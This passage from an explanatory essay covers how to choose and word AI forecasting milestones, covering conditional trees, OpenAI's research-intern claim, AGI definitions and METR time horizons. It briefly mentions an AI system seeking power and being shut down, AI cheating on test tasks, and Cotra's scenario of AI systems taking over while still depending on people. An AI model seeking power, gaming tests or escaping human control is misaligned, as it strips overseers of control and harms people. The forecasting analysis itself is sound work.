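The method also needs many experts and a skilled team to combine their answers, as Gruetzemacher acknowledged. The paper's sample map used randomly assigned dates for the starting technologies, so it illustrated the method without forecasting anything. The simulation can't correct for an arrow missing from the map. If Cremer and Whittlestone had added dates to their map in 2021, their forecasts would have looked precise but still assumed that progress would follow their arrows.

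### Ranking milestones by how much they would change a forecast

Planners can also choose milestones without knowing what causes what, by asking how much they would learn from seeing each one reached or missed.

Suppose a planner thinks there is a 30% chance that AI systems will do most AI research by 2032. The planner considers watching for an AI system that completes a good week-long research project by the end of 2027. The planner thinks this milestone has an 80% chance of being met if AI systems will do most AI research by 2032, and a 20% chance if they won't.

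In 100 possible futures, automation would come in 30, and AI systems would reach the milestone in 24 of those (80% of 30). In the other 70 futures, they would reach it in 14 (20% of 70). AI systems therefore reach the milestone in 38 futures, and automation follows in 24 of these, or 63%. They miss it in 62 futures, and automation still comes in 6 of these, or about 10%. Either result would move the planner's estimate far from the initial 30%.

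By contrast, the planner thinks a top score on a popular coding benchmark has a 90% chance of happening if automation is coming and an 80% chance if it is not. A top score would raise the forecast only from 30% to 33%. A miss would change the forecast more, lowering it to 18%, but the chance of a miss is only 17%. The planner should expect to learn little from this milestone, even if automation would be impossible without it.

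Researchers call the expected change in someone's beliefs the *value of information*. One way to measure it is by the share of uncertainty that an answer would remove on average. For the planner, that share is about 27% for the week-long project and about 1% for the benchmark.

The Forecasting Research Institute used this idea to choose questions about AI risk. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, along with three "superforecasters" (generalists with excellent forecasting records). They asked each person how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, then which earlier events, each at least 10% likely, would change that estimate most.

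A *conditional tree* shows the answers as branches, with a new estimate at the end of each. The events in the tree do not have to cause one another. The team turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters quickly rated them all. The superforecasters and some experts then spent more time on a smaller set. The table gives the average share of uncertainty about extinction that answering some of these questions would remove.

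| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response does not noticeably reduce the risk | 6.3% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from voting, moving freely or using their money | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and apparently safe | 0.4% | 14.7% |
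| Before 2040, AI reaches parity with human intelligence | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| By 2030, AI systems make over $1 million a year in purchases by themselves | 0.02% | 1.0% |

Visible harm would have changed the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk the most, and purely technical milestones would have changed them very little. The superforecasters gave human-machine parity before 2040 a 53% chance, but on average it would not have changed their estimate of the risk. They started from an average extinction risk of about 0.25%, compared with 17% for the experts, and seem to have doubted that capable AI would lead to extinction. A planner therefore needs to know whose forecast a milestone is supposed to change and what that forecast is about, since the same parity milestone could be very informative about jobs.

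McCaslin and colleagues also compared their questions with popular ones from two forecasting websites. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, theirs were on average nine times more informative to the superforecasters. This is decent evidence that asking people what would change their minds yields better questions than choosing popular ones.

The rankings of individual questions are much weaker evidence. Only four to six experts answered each one, and the differences between questions were not statistically significant. The two highest superforecaster scores each depended heavily on one person. The quick ratings were also a poor filter for the experts. The question about AI purchases was a random pick from the low-rated half, but the experts ranked it second among the questions for 2030.

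Judging by the superforecasters' forecasts, 13 of the 15 questions in the final set would each remove less than 2% of the uncertainty. Most of the questions were therefore more like the benchmark in the invented example than the week-long project, even though experts had proposed nearly all of them as informative.

### What would change AI researchers' minds

AI research automation is a natural place to apply these methods because it could lead to many other developments. *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, uses research automation as one of two main branching points. In the fast scenarios, automation drives rapid progress toward general-purpose agents. In the gradual ones, progress levels off and AI systems stay more specialised.

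*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, mainly from leading AI companies and universities. The questions included which milestones might show that AI was speeding up its own development, and what evidence would change the participants' minds. Milestones came up in 22 of the interviews.

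Coding ability was the most common milestone, with eight mentions. A professor in China suggested an AI system writing 10,000 lines of code without an error, because such a system could rebuild most of PyTorch, a standard machine learning toolkit. Several participants pointed to METR's time horizons, and one at an AI company was waiting for the horizon to reach 40 hours.

Five participants wanted a demonstration that AI could do research on its own, even if unreliably. One example was an AI system that trained a 7-billion-parameter model with very little human help. Three mentioned growth in productivity, up to the point where companies no longer need researchers. Three wanted to measure how much AI speeds up researchers, perhaps by a factor of ten. Two would watch whether companies started keeping their best systems for internal use.

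These counts are rough. The researchers invited 182 people and did not choose them at random, and the first author sorted the answers alone. The questions were also open-ended, so a participant who never mentioned coding may still have considered it important.

The most popular milestone may not be the most informative. Seventeen participants expected AI to get very good at programming first and then gradually take over research. Fifteen, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between carrying out research and coming up with good ideas, which they often expected to be harder for AI. A sceptic who already expects excellent AI programmers would learn little from seeing one.

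Milestones for research ideas should divide the two sides better. A doctoral student who doubted that language models could have groundbreaking ideas suggested as a milestone that an AI system propose a new approach to the later stages of training and show that it works on a large model. Another participant would be persuaded if models got better at judging research ideas in fields they had not trained on.

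Judgement could also be a bottleneck in Cremer and Whittlestone's sense. A researcher at an AI company argued that the key threshold is when a model can evaluate its own answers, because progress would no longer have to wait for people to check them. Two other participants thought that AI could generate ideas relatively easily, and that the real obstacle was telling good ones from bad. This makes judgement a promising canary, but it is much harder to test than coding. As the doctoral student pointed out, even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which research ideas will matter.

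## Wording a milestone so that it can be judged

Cremer and Whittlestone's map included no tests, so people who agree that flexible memory is important can still argue about whether language models have it. Forecasters try to prevent such arguments by writing *resolution criteria*, the rules for judging whether a system has reached a milestone. They write them in advance because people who already know the results tend to favour whichever reading suits them.

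Two sensible people could look at the same AI system in January 2029 and disagree about nearly every part of this invented milestone, even though it sounds fairly precise: "By the end of 2028, an AI system will complete, without human help, a software project that takes a skilled engineer a month."

### What the rules have to fix

The rules should first say which tasks count and how testers will sample them, because AI systems' abilities are very uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents at OpenAI handled most checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model. A company that could pick its own software project would naturally pick one that suited its system. The tasks should also resemble the work that people care about, since GPT-4 could pass the US bar exam but could not do a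 lawyer's job.

A milestone also needs a success rate. An AI system that finishes one project in twenty has technically completed a project, but few companies would use it. The choice of tasks and success rate can greatly change the result. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used benchmark scores to estimate the length of the tasks that AI systems should be able to finish 80% of the time. The estimate was 33 times as long as the tasks that OpenAI's agents finished at that rate in the company's own research.

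The number of projects in the test matters too. Suppose the pass mark is 80% and a system's true success rate is 70%. On a test of 10 projects, it would pass 38% of the time by luck. On a test of 50, it would pass only 8% of the time. But if its developer could run the 50-project test five times, with fresh projects each time, and publish the best result, the chance of a lucky pass would rise to about a third. The rules therefore need to limit the number of attempts.

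"A skilled engineer" is also vague. Someone who wrote the original program might finish in a week what takes a newcomer a month. The rules have to specify who is in the human comparison group and whether testers will time those people or estimate how long they would take.

Milestones also need to specify the tools and budget a system is allowed. With enough money, a developer could run a system on the same project a thousand times and keep the best version. That might be a real capability, but it differs from finishing the project for less than an engineer's salary. A system with internet access may find the finished project online instead of building it.

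Human help is easy to underestimate. An engineer who tells the system "the fault is in the payment module" may have done the hardest part of the job. The milestone's rules could ban all help, or allow people to answer questions about what the client wants but not about how to build it.

The judge should have no stake in the answer and, if possible, should not know whether a person or a machine did the work. In 1984 a publisher released *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a book of rambling prose and poetry by the computer program Racter. It would have met the milestone "the first published book by an AI", although the publisher is unlikely to have wanted the same book from a human author.

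The judge will need evidence, such as full records of each attempt, and outsiders will need enough of it to check the verdict. The deadline has to apply to a particular event, because a system might pass in a company's private tests in 2028 and reach the public in 2029. The rules should also say what happens if nobody runs the test.

Here is the milestone again with these gaps filled:

> Before 1 January 2029, an independent testing organisation reports that one AI system has succeeded at at least 40 of 50 software projects, with one attempt at each. Developers may enter a system only once. The testers draw the projects at random from at least 500 that companies finished in the previous year and never published. Each project took one engineer between 140 and 180 recorded working hours. The engineer had at least five years' experience but was new to that company's software. The system gets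 the engineer's written brief and the same software tools, and may use up to $10,000 of computing per project. Nobody helps it after it starts. Three engineers with no stake in the result review the system's version and the original engineer's version without knowing which is which, and decide by majority whether each meets the client's requirements. The testers publish every verdict and give outside auditors the full records. If nobody has run the test by the deadline, the question is void.

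The numbers are arbitrary. Another author could reasonably choose a 50% success rate or ten times the budget, but someone has to choose them before the test. The test would also require up to $500,000 of computing for each system and probably take months of reviewers' time.

The new version is narrower than the old one. A system could pass and still do very badly on projects where the client keeps changing the requirements. Precise wording often creates this problem, and authors can reduce it by writing down why they care about the milestone, so that readers notice if a system satisfies the wording but not its purpose.

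### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI announced a milestone with a date, and in September 2026 it declared that it had reached the milestone. The wording of the milestone changed between the two announcements.

OpenAI's leaders gave a date and a rough scale for their "intern-level AI research assistant", but no test for judging whether they had built it. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, said in the original livestream that it was "plausible" OpenAI would have the assistant by the following September. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reports that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, described it as a system that would significantly accelerate human research. Altman also wrote that the intern would run on hundreds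 of thousands of GPUs, the chips used for AI, and that OpenAI might "totally fail".

About six months before the deadline, an interviewer asked Pachocki how OpenAI would know that it had reached the milestone. He answered that an intern differs from a fully automated researcher in how long it can work by itself and how specific its instructions have to be. He gave examples of suitable instructions, such as trying a particular idea for improving a model or running an evaluation differently, but did not mention a test or a number (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*). In March 2026 he gave a more measurable description, a system that could take on tasks "that would take a person a few days" (The Decoder, *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*).

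The declaration came on September 6, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). It defined a research intern as a system able to do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition no longer included the significant acceleration of research or the GPUs. "Well-defined" and "under human direction" made the goal easier, although Pachocki had said in the spring that the tasks would be specific. Changing "a person" to "a skilled researcher" made the goal a little harder.

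Much of OpenAI's evidence was about how heavily its staff used AI agents. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The research organisation as a whole used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of one agent running, so 3.1 of them is about 25 hours of running time, usually from several agents at once. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as more than three days of research output for each human day. But the figure measures how long agents ran, so an agent that spent all night failing to fix a bug would have raised it.

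OpenAI also found that the agents' success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. Over the previous six months, however, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

The table compares the claim with the checklist.

| What the rules should fix | What OpenAI fixed |
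|---|---|
| Tasks and sampling | "Well-defined" research tasks; the evidence came from tasks its researchers chose to give to agents |
| Success rate | No pass mark |
| Human comparison group | A skilled researcher, with task times estimated |
| Tools and budget | No limit |
| Human help | "Under human direction", with no limit on interventions |
| Judge | OpenAI, using its own automated classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded |
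| Evidence | Charts, totals and notes on methods |
| Deadline | September 2026, which was clear from the start |

Only the deadline was specific enough for an outsider to check. Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the assessment. OpenAI also did not say which model had reached the goal, and its newest model, Astra, had been under extra security restrictions since August.

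OpenAI may also have overstated the agents' success rate by leaving out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. For example, if agents clearly succeed at 40 tasks out of 100, clearly fail at 40 and leave 20 in doubt, the reported success rate is 50%. If the 20 doubtful tasks were failures, the true rate is 40%.

OpenAI's claim is still plausible by its own September definition. The definition allows as much human direction as necessary and sets no minimum success rate, so a few good examples of tasks lasting several days would arguably be enough. It is much less clear that OpenAI had a system people could treat like a human intern. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarised a second OpenAI report, published in November. In October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour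 tasks, up from 13%. If the trend across task lengths continues, agents working alone would complete fewer than 35% of tasks lasting several days. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

OpenAI may have done all this in good faith. It called its measurements preliminary and published figures that weakened its own case, including the one on interventions. But it could have settled the matter better by giving the same tasks to human interns and to agents, and asking researchers to judge the results blind. The closest thing to such a comparison came in July, when Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, told the reporter Stephanie Palazzolo that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. However, he was giving his own opinion of his employer's product.

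### What would settle the 2028 goal

OpenAI's next milestone is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, but descriptions of it refer to quite different events. In October 2025 it was a system that could deliver larger research projects autonomously, according to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*. By March 2026 it was a group of agents that could work on problems in mathematics, physics, biology and politics, according to The Decoder. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote only that AI systems working with human researchers might be doing "a significant fraction of our research" (*Built for broad benefit*). The September declaration described a system that works under human supervision on deep learning and on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

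The June version is so loose that a company might already be able to claim it has met the milestone. OpenAI's rival Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, where "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. Many people would call that a significant fraction, but someone holding OpenAI to the October 2025 version would reasonably disagree that it meets the milestone.

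Suppose OpenAI means a system that can run research projects by itself. Outside experts could collect 30 questions about deep learning and alignment that research groups have recently answered but not yet published. The system would receive a one-paragraph description of each question, with no plan for answering it. It would have the same computing budget as the human group and up to three months. Reviewers would compare the two sets of results without knowing which was which, and other researchers would try to reproduce the system's findings. If the reviewers rated its work at least as good as the human group's on half of the questions, OpenAI would have a strong claim to have reached the milestone.

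This test would leave out the choice of question, which Kahn considers part of the 2028 goal. Reviewers could rate the system's own proposals, but several of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought telling good ideas from bad was the hardest part of research. Waiting until a model succeeds and then tracing where its ideas came from may be more reliable. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's November report began to do this. Interviewees attributed a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people, but said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped to generate key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The goal could be that at least half of the improvements in a new model, weighted by how much each contributed, came from ideas that an AI system proposed without being asked for them specifically.

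Either version would need a judge from outside OpenAI. METR's November 2026 assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving shows that a company can give outsiders access to internal data for this purpose, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. OpenAI could avoid some of this problem by publishing its criteria well before March 2028 and agreeing in advance on what the judge may see and publish.

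### Is AGI a milestone at all?

Altman said in October 2025 that he would rather define an automated researcher than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI, a term he said had become "hugely overloaded" (TechRadar, *OpenAI roadmap revealed*). OpenAI knew this problem well because it had signed a contract that depended on the term.

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft gave Microsoft rights to use OpenAI's technology, but not AGI, and let OpenAI's board decide when AGI had arrived. OpenAI would therefore judge an event that ended some of Microsoft's rights. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves plenty of room for argument about "most". In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They also made such a declaration matter less by extending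 Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models to 2032, even if AGI came first.

The forecasting website Metaculus wrote a much more precise definition for its question on "human-machine intelligence parity". A machine would take a two-hour exam against three graduate students from leading universities, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. Experts would choose questions that favoured the students. Everyone could use the internet, and a neutral marker would score the answers blind. To pass, the machine would need to beat at least two of the students. These rules cover most of the checklist, but a machine could pass the exam and still be unable to do most people's jobs.

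The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that every definition of AGI has such problems. Whether a system meets a definition based on effects, like OpenAI's, depends as much on the world as on the system. For instance, whether an AI system outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on patients, so a laboratory test can't settle the question. A definition based on test performance, like the one Metaculus used, encourages developers to build systems that pass the tests but aren't very useful. A definition based on a system's inner workings, such as whether it truly understands cause and effect, is hard to apply because those workings are hard to observe.

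Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that a declaration of AGI would not be actionable, meaning that it would not give businesses or governments a reason to do anything differently. The first atomic bomb had unmistakably worked, and it changed world politics almost at once, but they think neither would be true of AGI. Companies took decades to reorganise around electricity and computers, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread just as slowly. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. In their view, a very capable system that people keep under supervision need not be a turning point for safety.

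One possible reply is that a milestone can be actionable without marking a sudden change. Countries set a voting age even though nobody's judgement improves overnight on their eighteenth birthday. A government could likewise attach a rule to some level of AI capability simply because the rule needs a threshold. But officials would have to be able to tell which systems had reached it, so using AGI as the threshold would still require a definition they could apply.

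A more serious disagreement is about how quickly AI will spread where it matters most. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once systems were capable enough. AI companies are already trying to automate their own research as fast as they can. If that made AI progress much faster, slow adoption by hospitals and banks would offer little reassurance. OpenAI's heavy use of agents supports Cotra's view that adoption will be fast, but it does not show how much faster research will become.

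Narayanan and Kapoor think that bottlenecks will probably limit such a speed-up, but they want early warning systems in case they are wrong. They also note that AGI could arrive well before or well after AI systems start to improve themselves rapidly. So both sides have reason to track the automation of AI research directly, whatever they think of AGI.

### Substitutes for AGI

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed replacing the single milestone with *levels of AGI*. They rate an AI system by how it compares with people, across a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills:

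| Level | Performance on most of the tasks |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | At least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least as good as the top 1% |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

"Levels of AGI" placed the 2023 version of ChatGPT at the "Emerging" level. It uses a separate scale for how independently people let a system work, which separates capability from power much as Narayanan and Kapoor would want.

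With levels, two people arguing about whether a system "is AGI" may discover that one means "Competent" and the other "Virtuoso". But a system's level still depends on which tasks are tested. Suppose a system beats 99% of skilled adults at 45 tasks out of 100 and only 40% of them at the other 55. It falls short of "Competent" because it reaches the median on fewer than half of the tasks. If the testers dropped 20 of its weak tasks, its 45 strong ones would be more than half of the remaining 80, and it would be rated "Virtuoso".

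The policy researcher Helen Toner argues that AGI was a useful term while AI was far from any version of it, but no longer is, because today's systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others. She suggests that people who expect a dramatic change should name the milestone that would cause it. Someone worried about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build ever better ones, could talk about fully automated AI research, and someone worried about permanent job losses could talk about AI that adapts to new work as well as people do. Both are better than AGI because each is tied to a change that people care about. They still need resolution criteria, and "fully" automated research could be as hard to judge as OpenAI's 2028 goal if people still set priorities and approve experiments.

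Cotra's substitute is a *self-sufficient AI population*. This is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they need, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. In early 2026 Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

A company would find it hard to weaken this milestone, because AI systems that need people to repair power lines plainly aren't self-sufficient. The milestone is also tied to a specific danger, since AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would destroy themselves too. It depends on how widely people deploy AI as well as on what AI can do. Cotra considers this an advantage, because anyone who expects AI companies and chip factories to automate slowly is disagreeing about the future rather than about a definition.

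The obvious drawback is that nobody can run the test. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots and AI systems do most of the work and no one is sure whether the few people still working could be replaced. A judge would have to rely on smaller trials, such as checking whether a chip factory and its power supply can run for a year without anyone going inside. Cotra also warns against waiting for the milestone before taking precautions, because AI systems might be able to take over while they still depend on people for some physical work.

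## Measuring progress toward a milestone

Testing AI systems on the month-long software project is too expensive to repeat every few weeks just to track progress. A planner can instead follow a cheaper indicator and write down in advance how it relates to the milestone. For example, the planner might write, "We expect a system to pass once METR estimates that it succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person 160 hours."

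That link can break in several ways. Real projects may be harder than test tasks of the same length. The testers may change the tasks, so that 160 hours this year means something different from 160 hours last year. They may run out of hard tasks long before systems reach a time horizon of 160 hours. Developers may also train their systems on the kind of work in the test. METR's time horizon is a good indicator for studying these problems because METR has documented it unusually well.

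### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. The study combined two sets of tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench, with 66 new shorter ones. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people between one second and 16 hours. Looking up a fact online might take four minutes, while a task of several hours might involve debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new fault. Each task is self-contained, and a program scores the result.

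METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They have about five years' experience on average, usually get the same instructions and tools as the AI system, and work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task, but that METR had no usable timings for 29% of tasks and relied on an expert's estimate.

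The AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating. The time the system takes does not affect its score. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, and the system may finish them in much less time.

The human timings are probably the weakest part of the method. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed them and found that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. If METR's timings were all off by as much as individual people typically differ, every horizon could be 2.3 times too long or too short. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's figures therefore seem more reliable for how fast AI is improving than for exactly what it can do today. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR may have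 given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the trend.

METR's human comparison group suits the month-long project well because its professionals are new to each task, just as the milestone's engineers are new to the company's software. The scoring is a worse match. Three engineers would judge whether a project meets a client's requirements, and METR has found that AI systems do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program checks it.

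The match would be even worse for milestones outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. For questions about videos, the time humans need barely predicted whether AI would succeed, so a "time horizon" would mean little for them.

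### Why the 50% and 80% horizons differ

METR fits a curve to each system's results, using the formula

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance that the system completes a task that takes a person *t* minutes. A higher *α* means a more capable system, and *β* measures how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success.

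At a 50% success rate, the odds of success are even and their natural logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*) minutes. At 80%, the odds are four to one and their logarithm is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((*α* − 1.39)/*β*) minutes, which is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/*β*).

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, about 5.5 times its 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. This implies a *β* of about 0.57, which means that each doubling of task length multiplied the odds of success by 0.57. GPT-5 would have had a 36% chance of success at a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, and 24% at one four times as long.

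The difference matters for the month-long project, whose rules require 40 successes out of 50, or 80%. If *β* stayed the same, a system with an 80% horizon of 160 hours would have a 50% horizon of nearly 880 hours. A planner who mistakenly used a 50% horizon of 160 hours as the threshold would declare the milestone reached about two and a half doublings too early.

A system's chance of success can also vary between tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean an even chance at each one. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-5 would be much more useful to an employer who could tell these groups apart.

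Many employers would want 99% reliability, but METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate. If scoring mistakes made 2% of tasks impossible, even a perfect system would score only 98%.

The formula assumes that every doubling of length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this using METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Allowing for this flat stretch gave better predictions on tasks held out from the fitting. They also see no reason to assume that the formula will hold for tasks much longer than the present ones, which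 a planner watching for month-long projects has to assume.

### What happened when METR changed its tasks

In January 2026 METR replaced version 1.0 of its task set with version 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, usually because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a system could easily cheat. The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimates for the rest. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, which had little effect.

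The same AI systems got different horizons:

| System | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Estimated horizons fell for the older systems and rose for the newer ones, which made the trend steeper. Since 2023, horizons had doubled every 165 days on the old version and every 131 days on the new one, although AI progress had not sped up between the two calculations. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and considers them better overall.

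The doubling time in METR's trend since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this does not show that the change was harmless, because METR did not retest the systems from before 2023. It combined their old scores with new scores for later systems.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) estimated how to convert horizons from one version to the other by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons of seven systems that METR had tested on both. A slope of 1 would mean that every horizon had changed by the same percentage, leaving the doubling time unchanged. The slope was 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390).

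With that slope, when a system's horizon doubles on the old version, it grows by a factor of 2^1.206, or about 2.3, on the new one. A doubling time of seven months becomes 7 ÷ 1.206, or about 5.8 months. The confidence interval gives a range of 5.0 to 6.9 months. As a rough check, the same slope would shorten METR's doubling time of 165 days to 137, fairly close to the 131 METR found.

Seven systems are too few for a very precise estimate. Dropping any one of them gives a slope between 1.126 and 1.275, and Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% change in scale would take about 31 systems. A tester can reduce this problem by running the same weak, middling and strong systems on both versions. Anyone who quotes a horizon should at least give the version, and should convert scores from different versions before drawing a single line through them.

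### Most of the evidence comes from one programme

The slope was part of a broader audit in which Costa collected public evidence up to 12 August 2026 on 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions. Forecasters often want to relate capability to training compute (the computation used to train a system), partly because they can estimate how much compute companies will buy. But only seven of the 62 systems had both a training compute estimate and a METR horizon.

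Compute estimates and METR horizons mostly cover different systems. All 35 open-weight systems in the sample, whose parameters anyone can download, had compute estimates, but none had a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a METR horizon, but 19 had no compute estimate, including every closed system released in 2026. Only seven systems had both, too few to separate the effect of more compute from that of better training methods or data. Forecasters also can't treat the missing figures as random, because companies decide which to disclose.

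METR's version 1.1 supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative findings in the record. These 52 findings share the same tasks, human timings and formula, so they do not independently confirm one another. If METR had overestimated how long people need for its longest tasks, it would have overstated the time horizons of all the leading systems. The problem is a lack of other long-running programmes. Costa credits METR with documenting its own limitations well enough for outsiders to study them.

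Costa worked alone and chose the systems partly because they suited an analysis of compute and capability. Costa also lists four known systems that the sample omits. The 73.2% figure therefore describes this sample and could be quite different in another. Developers also have private measurements that a public audit cannot include.

### The latest horizons and the ceiling

Much of the record depends on METR, so it is a serious problem that leading systems have nearly reached the limit of its version 1.1 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the task set was nearly saturated and contained few very long tasks. The top of the interval is more than 12 times the bottom, an increase that would take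 over 15 months if horizons doubled every 131 days.

The interval is also lopsided. Even measured in doublings, the upper bound of 66 hours is much further from the estimate than the lower bound of 5.3 hours. Testers need failures to establish an upper limit. When a system succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% at a task length beyond nearly all of those tested, and small changes in the results can move that point a long way.

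In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with the notice "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." The month-long project is ten times that length, so version 1.1 of the suite could not have shown whether a system was ready for it.

On 20 November, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing figures from The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about the 40-hour horizon that one of Field and colleagues' interviewees was waiting for.

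Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Longer tasks make it possible to test more capable models, but timing several professionals for a week on each task is slow and expensive, so testers may have to rely more on estimates of how long the tasks take people.

Some of the new tasks call for judgement rather than an answer that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its researchers considered none of them useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A one-week horizon on software tasks therefore doesn't mean that AI can replace a researcher for a week.

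### Combining many benchmarks into one index

One way around a ceiling is to combine many benchmarks and keep adding harder ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, does this with *item-response theory*, statistical methods that exam designers use to compare students who have answered different questions. The method estimates how capable each system is and how hard each test is, using systems that have taken more than one test to link the results.

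Suppose, as a simplified example, that a system scores 80% on an old benchmark and 20% on a new one. The logarithms of its odds are 1.39 and −1.39, so the new benchmark is 2.77 units harder. A later system takes only the new benchmark and scores 50%, where the logarithm of its odds is zero. Adding 2.77 gives it an expected score of about 94% on the old benchmark. The index can then compare the later system with systems that took only the old benchmark.

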